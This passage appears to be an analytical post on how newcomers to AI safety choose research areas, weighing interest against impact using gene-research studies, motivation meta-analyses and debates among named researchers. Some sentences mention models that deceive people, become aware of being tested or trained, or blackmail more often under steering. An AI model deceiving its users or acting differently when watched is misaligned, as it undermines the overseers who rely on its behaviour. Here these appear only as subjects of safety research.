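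They used 36 data sources to describe each gene by 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and how active it is in the liver. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data, then used it to predict how many papers biologists had published on each of the other 10%. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. The predicted ranking of genes had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A model using 15 of the features reached 0.61. Other biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily researchers can study a gene with traditional methods.

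Early choices also lasted. The 16% of genes that biologists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The same approach also predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave a correlation of just 0.43.

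Biologists gave importance some weight. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but got about 13 times as much attention as the least studied ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had sorted the genes by attention and nobody knows how much extra attention an important gene deserves. The funding result is better evidence, since spending on a gene followed its known role in disease less closely than it followed the other features.

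McManus and colleagues published a response to the study. In *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"* (2018), the researchers agreed that biology had been extraordinarily successful but said it still needed to broaden its view. A crowded science can thus make plenty of progress, and that progress makes the neglected questions easy to overlook.

In a later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson and colleagues looked for the point at which scientists drop neglected genes. They examined 148 studies of gene activity, which together had found changes in 18,295 genes but named only 161 in their titles and abstracts. No title has room for thousands of genes, but scientists mostly named ones that were already heavily studied. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically been cited more, although scientists may fear that an obscure gene will make a paper less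 influential. In large surveys like these 148 studies, the choice of gene made no clear difference to citations.

This research fits some choices within interpretability well. Segerie claims that researchers chose to study induction heads because they were easy to study. Nanda told Wiblin that some people were still working out how networks do small algorithmic tasks, which had been a popular kind of project three years earlier but which he no longer found very productive. Like the genes that biologists found first, these tasks had methods and earlier papers that a beginner could build on.

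This comparison is harder to make between interpretability and the rest of AI safety. Biologists have a complete list of human genes and can look for signs that a gene matters without counting the papers about it. AI safety researchers have no list of all the projects they could do, and no agreed measure of which ones matter. Stoeger and colleagues suspected that other sciences follow the same pattern, but did not test this. They measured how easy genes were to study, not how beautiful people found them, so their result supports John Wentworth's explanation, that researchers drift towards easy problems, more than nerd-sniping. Because they compared topics within biology, they did not have to ask whether the popular genes had drawn people into the subject who would otherwise have stayed out.

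Stoeger and colleagues' findings give a reason to doubt that better tutorials alone would spread newcomers more evenly. They found that 27% of the genes had never been the focus of a full paper, although for 83% of these, biologists already had data that could help them plan experiments. New technology had made the neglected genes easier to study, yet the imbalance had hardly changed since 2000. They thought this was partly because choosing an obscure gene may be risky for a junior scientist's career, and they wanted funders to give stable, long-term support to people who explore neglected topics. AI safety is a much smaller field, so a single organisation can do more to change the balance, as MATS did when it cut interpretability's share of its winter 2025 programme.

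## Does intrinsic interest sustain a research career?

MATS can move places from interpretability to AI control, but it can't make the people who fill them enjoy control. If interest sustains a research career, some of those people will do worse work or give up. This argument rests on two claims, that people do better research when they enjoy it and that they keep at it for longer. Performance is easier to study than persistence, because an experimenter can measure it in an afternoon, while a career takes decades.

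### Do people do better work when they enjoy it?

In the meta-analysis *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) pooled results from 183 samples, with 212,468 people in total, from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. Each study had measured how motivated people were to do a task for its own sake and how well they did it. After correction for unreliable measurements, the average correlation between the two was 0.26 across all samples and 0.34 in the 42 workplace samples.

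A correlation, ρ, is easier to judge as a bet. Pick two workers at random. If interest and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the more interested worker is also the better performer is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With ρ = 0.34, this comes to 61%, compared with 50% by chance. Cerasoli and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.26, at which about 42% of people with above-average interest would still perform below average. Their conclusion that people who enjoy a task will rarely perform poorly at it is therefore too strong.

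Enjoyment matters more for work judged by its quality, such as a research proposal, than for work measured by counting, such as the number of problems solved. The correlation between enjoyment and performance was 0.35 for quality and 0.26 for quantity. When the researchers compared interest with financial incentives, interest had a weight of 0.35 and incentives 0.06 for quality, while for quantity the weights were 0.24 and 0.33. This suggests that a good salary would not make up for boredom in someone whose job is to have good ideas. However, the figures for incentives came from a separate meta-analysis published in 1998, so the comparison is indirect.

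The overall average depends heavily on data from schools, because more than half of the participants came from a single sample of adolescents. The correlation was also higher when people rated their own performance (0.37) than when it was rated by someone else or taken from an independent record (0.26). People who enjoy their work may simply rate it more highly.

Very little of this evidence can show causation. Only five of the studies changed people's interest experimentally, too few to analyse separately. In the rest, people may have performed well because they enjoyed the task, or enjoyed it because they were good at it. Cerasoli and colleagues accept that both probably happen.

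### Scientists who file patents

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) studied people whose work is closer to AI safety research than that of schoolchildren or athletes. They were 1,707 people with American doctorates who did research and development at private companies. In 2001, the US National Science Foundation asked them to rate the importance of seven features of a job from 1 to 4. In 2003, it asked how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years. The average was 3.66, although 40% had none.

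The researchers then compared scientists in similar fields with similar experience, training and employers. They combined the ratings for intellectual challenge and independence, the two features closest to intrinsic interest. The last column of the table shows the difference in patent applications for scientists whose rating was one standard deviation higher, a typical distance from the average.

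| Feature of a job | Average importance | Difference in patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | 19% more (combined with independence) |
| Independence | 3.56 | 19% more (combined with challenge) |
| Salary | 3.49 | 16% more |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 | No clear difference |
| Job security | 3.40 | No clear difference |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | About 11% fewer |
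| Contribution to society | 3.25 | No clear difference |

Scientists who cared about money did almost as well as those who cared about challenge. But when Sauermann and Cohen compared only people at the same company, performance was much less strongly linked to caring about money, while its link to caring about challenge hardly changed. Part of the result for money may therefore reflect differences between companies, such as how they reward patents.

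Long hours didn't explain why people who wanted challenge applied for more patents. Their advantage stayed about the same once the researchers allowed for hours, even though the model predicted 87% more applications from someone working 59 hours a week than from someone working 40. The researchers suspect that motives affect how people use their time, such as which projects they choose and how widely they search for solutions, though they couldn't measure this directly. If they are right, someone who is bored by the work can't fully make up the difference by working longer hours.

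Wanting to contribute to society made no clear difference to how much scientists patented. This is weak evidence against choosing work for its impact, because patents measure only inventions that a company can own. A scientist who chose projects for their public benefit might file fewer patents and still do more good.

The results also show that, among scientists doing research rather than development, those who cared more about job security filed fewer patents, possibly because they chose safer projects. A student who picks interpretability because the skills will be useful in an ordinary machine learning job may therefore get little of the benefit that, according to the reply, comes from interest.

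This study can't establish causation either. The scientists rated their motives in 2001, but in 2003 they reported patents from about the previous five years, so some of the patents came before the ratings. Sauermann and Cohen looked for signs that success had changed people's motives and found none. They also controlled for the quality of each person's doctoral programme as a rough measure of ability, but talent that this measure misses could still produce both a taste for hard problems and many patents.

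Even if the effect is entirely causal, it is modest. Suppose the same pattern held for interest in a particular area of AI safety, and that a given amount of output in control did twice as much good as the same output in interpretability. Interest would then have to double a person's output to make interpretability the better choice. At 19% per standard deviation, that would take a difference in interest of about four standard deviations, which hardly anyone would have. The gain in productivity could therefore outweigh a small difference in value between two areas, but not a large one.

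The calculation changes if the person would abandon control after a year. Sauermann and Cohen's study provides no evidence on that, because it included only people who were working in research and development in both 2001 and 2003. This excluded anyone who had lost interest and left research in between.

### What scientists give up for science

Another way to find out how much people value interesting work is to see whether they accept less money for it. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, examined job offers to postdoctoral biologists. Many had several offers, so he could compare a job that let a person take part in science with another job offered to the same person.

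Comparing average salaries can hide the pay that people give up to do science. Suppose Ann, an outstanding biologist, has two offers to do science at $90,000 and one offer of other work at $100,000. Ben, who is less accomplished, has one offer to do science at $60,000 and two offers of other work at $70,000. Each would give up $10,000 by choosing science. Yet the average offer is $80,000 for both kinds of work, because Ann, who commands a higher salary, received two of the three science offers.

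Stern compared the job offers each biologist received and found that jobs with more science paid less. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but disappeared when he did not compare offers made to the same person. In *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Williams (2015) explains that scientists' taste for science lets employers pay them less, which Stern calls the preference effect. But science can also make a company's research more productive, which raises pay if the company shares the gains. The observed pay cut therefore probably understates how much scientists value the work.

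Comparing offers to one person removes differences between people but not every difference between jobs. A scientific post might also offer shorter hours or a more pleasant city. Job offers also show only what attracts someone to a job before they start it. A later study by Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann has the same limitation. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, capable people turn down large companies for riskier start-ups that pay less. Both studies make it plausible that newcomers to AI safety choose work they expect to enjoy, even if it means giving something up, but neither followed people to see whether they kept enjoying it.

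### Can seeing the impact keep people going?

Knowing that their work helps someone can also make people persist, as enjoyment can. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, 2007) reports a field experiment with staff at a fundraising organisation who telephoned people to ask for donations. One group of callers briefly met a person who had benefited from the money, a second read a letter from him and discussed it among themselves, and a third had no contact with him. A month later, the callers who had met him persisted more and performed better than both other groups.

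This experiment is better evidence of causation than the surveys, because the experimenters intervened and observed the result. It also measured persistence directly, though only over a month and in a job very unlike research. It weakens the claim that people need intrinsic interest to keep going, since the meeting presumably didn't make the phone calls more interesting.

Grant reported in 2008 that the wish to help others and enjoyment of the task strengthen each other. That would support the defenders of interpretability, because concern about AI risk would motivate newcomers more if they liked the work. But later research suggests that the wish to help others can motivate people even without much enjoyment. Among factory workers in Mexico, wanting to support their families helped keep performance up when the work held little interest.

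AI safety researchers cannot meet the people they have saved, because the catastrophe they prevented never happened. The nearest equivalent may be to let them watch a colleague use their method to check a real model before its release. The callers who only read and discussed a letter did less well than those who met its author, and many newcomers learn about AI risk through essays and reading groups, which are more like the letter than the meeting. If this finding carries over to AI safety, people who enter a less enjoyable area may need regular contact with those who use their work, which a training programme could arrange.

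### Daniel Tan's six months

Daniel Tan started out with the kind of enthusiasm that the reply relies on. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), he recalls hearing about sparse feature circuits, a technique that traces how the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) affect one another inside a model. He became "incredibly convinced" that such approaches would let researchers understand language models end to end, and committed himself fully to SAE research.

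At a hackathon, he built a tool for displaying these circuits. He then joined the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, where he and Jacob Drori tried to extend the technique using transcoders, networks trained to imitate part of a model in a more readable form. The work showed some promise but was mediocre in the end, and he came to think that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also searched Gemma-2b, a small Google model, for the circuits that make it refuse requests, and found little of interest.

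One researcher decided to leave mechanistic interpretability after six months of little progress. He considered himself reasonably competent, and partly blamed too little mentorship and collaboration, poor self-management, and mediocre research taste. "But I think the biggest issue is motivation," he wrote. He didn't like working on the field's basic methods. He wanted to learn about a model's goals and beliefs, and making large matrices slightly easier to handle felt too far removed from that.

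His case supports the reply because he had other reasons to stay. He had the skills, had already spent months on mechanistic interpretability, and thought the field was about to become really interesting. Practical demonstrations were beginning to beat simpler methods, and long-standing critics were withdrawing their doubts. He felt frustrated and conflicted about leaving at that point, but he still could not make himself want to do the work.

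Tan's experience also shows that early enthusiasm can be a poor guide to whether someone will enjoy the work. He had been excited by the prospect of understanding whole models, but he spent his days on the details of methods. If asked at the start which area would keep him interested, he would presumably have confidently named the wrong one. A newcomer can be fascinated by what Nanda calls the field's romantic vision and still not know whether they will enjoy a month of debugging an SAE.

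It is hard to tell how much his boredom contributed to the disappointing results and how much it resulted from them. He gives both as reasons for leaving, and a breakthrough in the second month might have changed how he felt about matrices. His loss of interest may also have partly reflected a sound judgement about the method, since Nanda's team turned away from basic SAE research within months.

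### Interest in which work?

Tan planned to start a MATS fellowship in January 2025 with Owain Evans, whose research had impressed him. Evans's group runs experiments on how models behave, such as its study of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't work out that B is A. Tan called his new approach "prosaic interpretability". He wanted to explore a question about how models think from several angles, without first committing to a theory of their internals. He therefore stayed in AI safety, and is one of the people whose early moves reduce the loss when interpretability attracts those who might do more good elsewhere.

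He most enjoyed looking for flaws in other people's interpretability research, which was broadly the subject of his first paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He pointed out that this kind of criticism also applies outside mechanistic interpretability. He liked clarifying concepts and testing claims, and many areas of safety need both.

The industrial scientists' ratings support the same conclusion. The scientists, who worked in fields from microbiology to electrical engineering, rated how much they valued intellectual challenge and independence in any job. Someone who strongly values challenge could also find it in AI control, for example. The research on motivation therefore supports telling newcomers to find work they enjoy, but it doesn't favor interpretability in particular.

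Some people may enjoy only a narrow range of research. Nanda says he would be much less effective outside interpretability, and he has at least spent a year on other research to compare it with. The same claim is less convincing from a student who has tried only one area, because they can't know that they would dislike the others.

### Do first impressions last, and can interest grow?

Sauermann and Cohen found that 77% of the scientists they studied gave intellectual challenge the same importance in 2003 as in 2001. This is weak evidence that a beginner's fascination with a particular method will last. Most of the scientists had little room to raise their rating, since the average was already 3.75 out of 4. They had also held their doctorates for almost 12 years on average, and a general liking for challenge can persist even if fascination with one method fades.

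The meta-analysis provides weak evidence that interest can grow. Across 37 samples, average age and average intrinsic motivation had a correlation of 0.42, as one would expect if people came to enjoy their work more with experience. However, the samples were of different people doing different things, and adults can leave a job they dislike far more easily than children can leave school. The older samples may have been more motivated because people who were bored had already left.

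Nanda's own history is a clearer example, because some of his interest seems to have come from his success with the grokking network. If he had judged by how he felt during his earlier internships, he might have concluded that AI safety did not suit him.

If success commonly produces interest in this way, interpretability has an advantage that has little to do with beauty. A beginner can get a result within days, feel capable, and start to enjoy the subject. The same person might have come to enjoy scalable oversight just as much if they hadn't given up before their first success. Mentors in other areas could test this by giving beginners a small project they can finish in the first week or two.

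MATS could also test whether first impressions are reliable by asking its fellows to rate their interest in their research area when they apply, after a month of work, and a year later. If the ratings at application predicted who was still interested after a year, newcomers would have good reason to trust their initial enthusiasm. If the ratings after a month were much better predictors, newcomers would benefit from working in an area for a few weeks before deciding how much they like it.

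## Can newcomers judge impact well enough to be guided by it?

A newcomer who could learn to enjoy several areas still has to choose one. Critics of interpretability's popularity think newcomers should base that choice on impact. Defenders reply that newcomers judge impact too poorly for this advice to help them.

That answer can mean that beginners judge impact badly because they know too little, in which case they could ask someone who knows more. It can also mean that even experts can't tell in advance what basic research will be good for. In that case, a mentor's or critic's opinion would be no better than a beginner's.

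### What two experts got wrong

If experienced researchers often misjudge a field's usefulness, beginners probably do no better. Segerie and Nanda are good cases for testing whether experienced researchers do, because both published their views of interpretability and later revisited them.

In early 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed his 2023 post claim by claim and marked how confident he was that he had been right.

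| Segerie's claim in 2023 | His later confidence that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor way to predict future systems | Over 90% |
| Junior researchers should spread out over more kinds of work | Over 90% |
| Its best use so far is outreach | 70–90% |
| Whatever you want to do with it, you can probably do better without it | 30–70% |
| Using it to check a model for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
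| Successful interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work | Under 10% |

He had also called the plan to list all of a model's features doomed from the start. Friends of his had tried SAEs without success, so he was surprised by how well they later worked, and he admitted he had been too confident. He thought he should have been more charitable about the value of simply understanding models better. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task outside interpretability.

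Segerie, who had been a sceptic, became more optimistic mainly because of SAEs. In the same year, researchers who used SAEs were losing hope in them, and Nanda's team published tests in which a much simpler method did better. In a talk that December, Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for the result he most admired, which was steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested. He added that "it's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research".

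These reversals show that in 2023 neither man could predict how a particular method would turn out. A student who asked both men about SAEs at the start of 2024 would have got two confident answers, and each man would have changed his within two years. The reversals don't show that either man reasons badly, since changing one's mind after seeing new results is good practice.

Their advice about which areas to work in changed much less. Segerie gave most of his 2023 recommendations the top mark, but he was grading himself, and there is no agreed measure of how much each area has reduced the risk. He conceded in the review that he would need numbers to settle whether two video makers had reduced the risk more than all interpretability research. He also withdrew his warning against building more dangerous models for demonstrations, because model organisms had proved useful, though he thought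 building them might be safe for only another year or two. His ranking may be right, but it has lasted partly because no result could easily have disproved it.

Daniel Tan's move away from SAE research is more encouraging for beginners. When Google DeepMind's team explained its own change of direction in December 2025, Tan commented that he had written something similar almost a year earlier. At the time he had only a general sense that ambitious work wasn't really succeeding, and he struggled to make the point concrete. He also expected the field to become very interesting soon, so his forecast was mixed. But it was better than his early faith in SAEs, which suggests that a few months of doing the work can teach a person more about its prospects than reading about it first.

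### Ngo's case for open-ended curiosity

Richard Ngo thinks the problem is more fundamental than inexperience. In a 2023 objection to Segerie's post, he asked readers to imagine listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. He returned to the argument in a December 2025 comment on Google DeepMind's post about its practical strategy. The team had asked researchers to consider theories of impact, comparative advantage and work that would pay off within ten years. Ngo expected such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

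Ngo offered what he called a provocative version of the claim: it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it, and the same is true of Darwin and evolution. Ngo also asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years, and the scarcity and tension they would have felt.

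Ngo still judges research, though. In 2023 he called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this alone was enough to recommend it. In 2025 he said that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent with goals, were roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He looks for work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, so he judges a project by what it could explain rather than by what people could do with the explanation. A beginner may find that just as hard to assess.

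Segerie replied that the 2023 version "proves too much", because anyone can claim that the uses of their research can't be imagined beforehand, even if it will never have any. He saw no way to tell promising directions from unpromising ones except to examine the arguments for each and list the main difficulties.

Ngo's "best bet" is an argument of that kind, and another commenter disputed it, writing that researchers who want a principled theory of deep learning should work on the mathematics of learning directly and use interpretability to find where the theories fail. Ngo doubted that such mathematics would connect with the real world, because earlier learning theory had done little to predict the success of neural networks. He may well be right, but a student who is persuaded to follow curiosity, and is curious about both the mathematics and interpretability, would still need an opinion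 on this dispute to choose between them.

His historical examples also come from a biased sample. We remember Newton and Darwin because their curiosity led to great discoveries. To judge how well curiosity works as a guide, we would also need to count the people whose curiosity led to nothing important. Newton spent years on alchemy. The benefits of mechanics and evolutionary theory also took generations to arrive. If very powerful AI is ten years away, a discovery that becomes useful in fifty years will come too late to make it safe.

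### Engineering, science and luck

Ngo had complained that much of the field had a "marginalist" mindset and wasn't even trying to solve the problem of making AI systems share human aims. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world happens through marginal improvements, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. He thought that some marginal work, including AI control and monitoring models' written reasoning, could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

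Ngo then regretted using the word "marginalist", because he had applied it to two separate complaints. One was about work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, and the other was about people who do try to make models safer but use the methods of engineering rather than science. Shah restated his claim to say that engineering-type work produces most progress. He cautioned that "engineering" here includes a lot of what most people call science, including much academic research.

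With that caveat, Shah's claim is easier to accept but weakens the case for curiosity less, since many academics who do ordinary, incremental science chose their topics out of interest. His argument works better as a warning to newcomers who think only a discovery on the scale of Newton's counts.

Ngo and Shah also differed over risk. Ngo accepted that engineering-type work might reduce the danger, but he thought this would take luck, and that such work could easily do harm too. He wanted contributions to be robustly positive. Shah replied that any action can backfire, even a donation to a malaria charity, and that the work as a whole still reduces risk substantially on average. He gave at least a 10% chance that any given part of AI safety makes things worse, including the scientific part, although he agreed that science was less likely to. A newcomer could accept all these estimates and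 still not know whom to follow, because part of the disagreement is about whether to avoid doing harm or to aim for the best average result.

### Did curiosity help to cause the problem?

Another commenter agreed with Ngo that curiosity drives great discoveries, but found this alarming. The commenter suggested that curiosity had been the main force behind progress in AI, and so behind the present danger, until commercial motives took over in the last few years. The commenter's own research had come from curiosity, and some of it, such as early work on cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good. The commenter hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their interests, because some safety problems are important but hard to see, and researchers who did not think strategically about them could make matters worse.

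Ngo answered that the early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought. In his view, the field paused that effort when it turned to deep learning and began pursuing scores that are easier to measure. He admitted that such stories are easy to make up after the fact. He suggested checking whether researchers avoided deep learning largely because critics said it gave no insight into thinking, but he had not done this himself. If that was their reason, the people who held back from deep learning were the curious ones.

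People can use an insight for purposes its discoverer didn't intend. Segerie has become less worried that interpretability will make AI more capable, but he wouldn't be very surprised if it led to a way of training models on much less data.

The commenter thought good strategy needs a lot of careful reasoning about consequences, but admitted that humans are very bad at it. Ngo replied that people who are bad at something should look for solutions that don't require much of it. Defenders of interpretability apply the same advice when they tell newcomers who can't estimate impact to rely on interest.

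The commenter had already given a reason to doubt this. Habits and virtues work well when the world changes slowly and people can learn from their mistakes. Curiosity has proved useful under those conditions, but it may be a less reliable guide when the world is changing fast and people may have only one chance to get things right.

### Galileo's telescope

In his 2023 comment, Ngo also imagined Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical uses. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) told the story more fully. Bau runs an interpretability lab, and a workshop had asked him to respond to Nanda's case for practical work.

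Bau compares practical interpretability to the spectacles that glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were selling by 1600. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own within days, and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles out at sea, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, though there was no practical reason to, and found moons around Jupiter.

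A reader named Davi objected that this made Galileo sound idle, when Galileo had worked for years on the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added some context about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and wrote that some questions are more important than others. This is a considerable concession, because if curiosity works best when aimed at an important question, newcomers have to judge which questions are important, and the defenders' reply was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

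Craftsmen had developed lenses to help people read, and the senators paid Galileo for spotting ships. His story therefore fits a field in which useful projects supply the tools and money that some people then use to explore.

Bau's argument covers goals beyond AI safety. He divides interpretability into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and asking what it means to think, and he considers the second most important. He would pursue the third even without a practical reason. Anyone who shares that aim has a good argument for following curiosity, but the argument does not show that curiosity is a good way to reduce the risks from AI.

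### Two tests for worthwhile research

Before most of these exchanges, one of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the December 2023 dialogue, had proposed a middle position. Research doesn't need a detailed account, worked out backwards from the goal, of how it will reduce risk. It should have at least one of two things:

1. A way to check it against reality. The easiest is to use the method for some task and show that its performance improves over time.
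2. A clear argument that the research will eventually be useful.

The sceptic was concerned about work with neither.

A beginner can apply the check against reality without forecasting anything, by looking up whether a method has beaten a simple alternative at a task that someone outside the field cares about. In 2024, a student who checked this for SAEs would have found plenty of charts showing lower reconstruction error but little evidence of practical use. The case for SAE research would then have had to rest on the argument that single neurons mix several concepts, which need to be separated. That argument was reasonable, but a newcomer would have had trouble judging how strong it was.

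The sceptic also thought it fine, and maybe great, for many people not to worry about usefulness, provided that some people do. Very speculative bets can be worth some resources even when researchers have little more than a hunch. This approach is sensible for a field, but it is hard to turn into advice for individuals because every newcomer who loves a puzzle can decide to be one of the people who needn't worry. It works only if someone else, such as a funder or a training programme, tracks how many people make that choice.

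Nanda has since adopted a routine that relies less on foresight. His team still follows its curiosity, but starts somewhere likely to be fruitful. For example, it has been reading records of Gemini 3's training, which contain a lot of strange behaviour. After a set time, ideally two weeks, the researchers look for an objective task that would show whether they have learned something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or problem. One commenter suggested exempting people who can explain both why such a task is hard to find for their problem and why the problem is still worth pursuing, and called this a much higher bar.

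A two-week check can catch a project that is making no progress. But it might also end work on an idea like Darwin's, which took decades to mature, so Ngo could fairly object that the check filters out the kind of work he wants more of. However, few first projects are of that kind.

### What follows if newcomers judge badly?

Even if beginners are poor judges of impact, as the defenders say, their estimates may still guide them better than interest does. Suppose a student is choosing between two areas, and the student's estimates of impact have a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth. By the formula used earlier for interest and performance, the student would pick the higher-impact area about 56% of the time, compared with 50% from following interest if interest is unrelated to impact.

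Interest might even lead newcomers slightly away from the problems where they would have the most impact. Newcomers to AI safety tend to have similar backgrounds and find similar problems appealing, so a problem that fascinates one of them has probably fascinated many others. If an extra person adds less in a crowded area, the most attractive problems may be those where a newcomer is needed least.

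A better version of the defenders' argument is that people who judge impact poorly lose little by ignoring their own estimates. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, estimates that correlate at 0.2 with true impact bring only a fifth of the gain that perfect estimates would, and working on something interesting may be worth more than that. This holds if the areas are fairly close in value, but if the best area is worth many times as much as the others, a fifth of the gain could still be large.

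Beginners also face an unusually hard comparison, because training programmes have usually rejected the hopeless projects before a newcomer sees the list, and the remaining projects are closer in value. Suppose projects have a true value out of 100, and a person's estimate of each is typically off by 20 points. They would rank two projects correctly 98% of the time if the values differed by 60 points, but only 57% of the time if they differed by 5. A student may therefore be quite good at recognising a bad project and still do little better than chance when choosing between two mentors' projects.

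Poor judgement also counts against the critics. If someone estimates that work on AI control does twice as much good as interpretability, part of that difference is probably error. With no reason to favour either area beforehand, a sensible correction is

corrected ratio = (estimated ratio)^r

where r is the share of the variation in such estimates that reflects real differences between areas. If r is 0.5, the twofold advantage shrinks to about 1.4. If r is 0.25, it shrinks to about 1.2. The same correction applies to anyone who is sure that interpretability is twice as valuable as control.

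If the defenders mean that inexperienced people judge impact badly, their argument doesn't apply to Segerie or Nanda, who have plenty of experience. The claim that nobody can foresee the uses of basic research does apply to them, but it also applies to Ngo's confidence in interpretability. That claim covers only basic research. People already know what they would do with a model that resists malicious inputs, so they can judge work on building one by its chance of success and the size of the benefit.

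Newcomers need very little foresight to check one part of Nanda's complaint. He thinks interpretability has too many applicants for its share of the work, and they can check this by counting applicants and places. The counts don't measure an area's value, but they can help someone choose between two areas that seem about equally valuable.

### Asking someone who knows more

Newcomers who lack knowledge can ask a mentor. Experienced researchers know which approaches have already failed, and can teach a student in an hour what might otherwise take six months to learn.

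But mentors usually work on what they find interesting, so their advice may pass their tastes on to newcomers. Suppose 30% of mentors work on interpretability, every mentor recommends their own area, and newcomers follow that advice. If newcomers hear from all mentors equally, 30% of them will choose interpretability. If interpretability mentors write and speak so much that newcomers hear from them twice as often as from other mentors, 46% will choose it. When those newcomers become mentors and the pattern repeats, the share reaches 63%, even if all the advice is honest and no newcomer finds interpretability beautiful.

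Dan Hendrycks thinks something like this happened. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's change of direction, he wrote that AI safety researchers should reflect on a culture of "genius worship", and named Chris Olah as the person being worshipped. He said he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, had left it out of a list of open safety problems he published in 2021, and thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. Many readers disagreed with him.

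If Hendrycks is right, at least one expert could judge the field's prospects well in advance. That would count against the claim that nobody can, though with enough experts making predictions, some will be right by luck. It would still have done little to help a student in 2021, who would have had to know that Hendrycks was a better guide than Olah, who could show striking results. Choosing which expert to trust takes much the same judgement that the student was hoping to get from an expert.

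The writer plex advises newcomers to form their own views, which would at least stop them all from copying the same few people. But these would still be beginners' views, so newcomers may do better to look for points on which experts with opposing views agree. Segerie, Nanda and Ngo disagree about how useful interpretability is, yet all three have suggested that too many newcomers choose it. Ngo based that on Segerie's figures for junior researchers, so the three opinions are not fully independent, and the figures are now three years old. The three agree much less about where the extra people should go instead.

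## How can a newcomer weigh interest and impact together?

Newcomers are bad at predicting impact, and they can't judge much from a first impression about what they will enjoy in a year. They can learn more about both by doing a few small projects. Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind value curiosity but think it often leads researchers astray, and they have published working rules meant to help researchers benefit from curiosity without pursuing unproductive tangents.

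### Short projects first

In September 2025, Nanda updated his advice to people starting in mechanistic interpretability. He recommends that they spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics and then start doing research even if they don't feel ready. He suggests spending the next two to four weeks on "throwaway" projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published result on a newer model.

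Nanda tells beginners not to worry about finding the best project, because choosing well is among the slowest research skills to learn. It can take months to find out whether a research question was a good one, while an experiment usually shows within hours whether it worked. Beginners can take their questions from papers or a mentor in the meantime. Nanda also warns that they often become confident in a research direction before they can recognise a bad one. If the project is short, they lose only a few days, and he thinks making that mistake once or twice can be a good lesson.

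After these first projects, he recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing each sprint at the end, and moving to something else unless the project is going very well.

When a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning its basics, Nanda replied that learning some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. Many applicants to his MATS stream spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects them to learn more about whether the work suits them this way than by reading papers. He added that this helps less with comparing theories of impact. Someone who spends a weekend on interpretability can find out that they like it, but they would need to spend another on AI control to know whether they like that less, and they still wouldn't know where their work is needed more.

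### Rules for following curiosity

Google DeepMind divides research into focused and exploratory projects. A focused project begins with a theory of impact. The researchers choose a stepping-stone goal, which they call a North Star, that would bring the impact closer, and turn it into a proxy task for today's models.

For example, MATS scholars Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted developers to have more control over what a model learns in training. Training data sometimes contains misleading clues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that let a capable model work out that it is being trained. As a proxy task, they trained a model on data where every example contained a misleading clue and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning it. Several methods failed, but deleting the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked.

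An exploratory project begins with curiosity, and the team has four rules for it:

1. Start in a setting where findings are likely to matter for several reasons, such as a current model that deceives people. The less other researchers have explored it, the better. Toy models and tiny language models don't qualify, because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones.
2. Set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, and recommends pausing every few days to ask what the big idea is. When time runs out, it helps to talk to someone outside the project.
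3. Find a proxy task that tests the insight. Researchers can invent the task afterwards, but it should not depend only on interpretability's own concepts. "Steering with this vector makes the model blackmail more often" is better evidence than "this SAE feature seems to represent test awareness".
4. If no such task turns up, move on. Anyone who wants to continue can set a second time limit, but only once.

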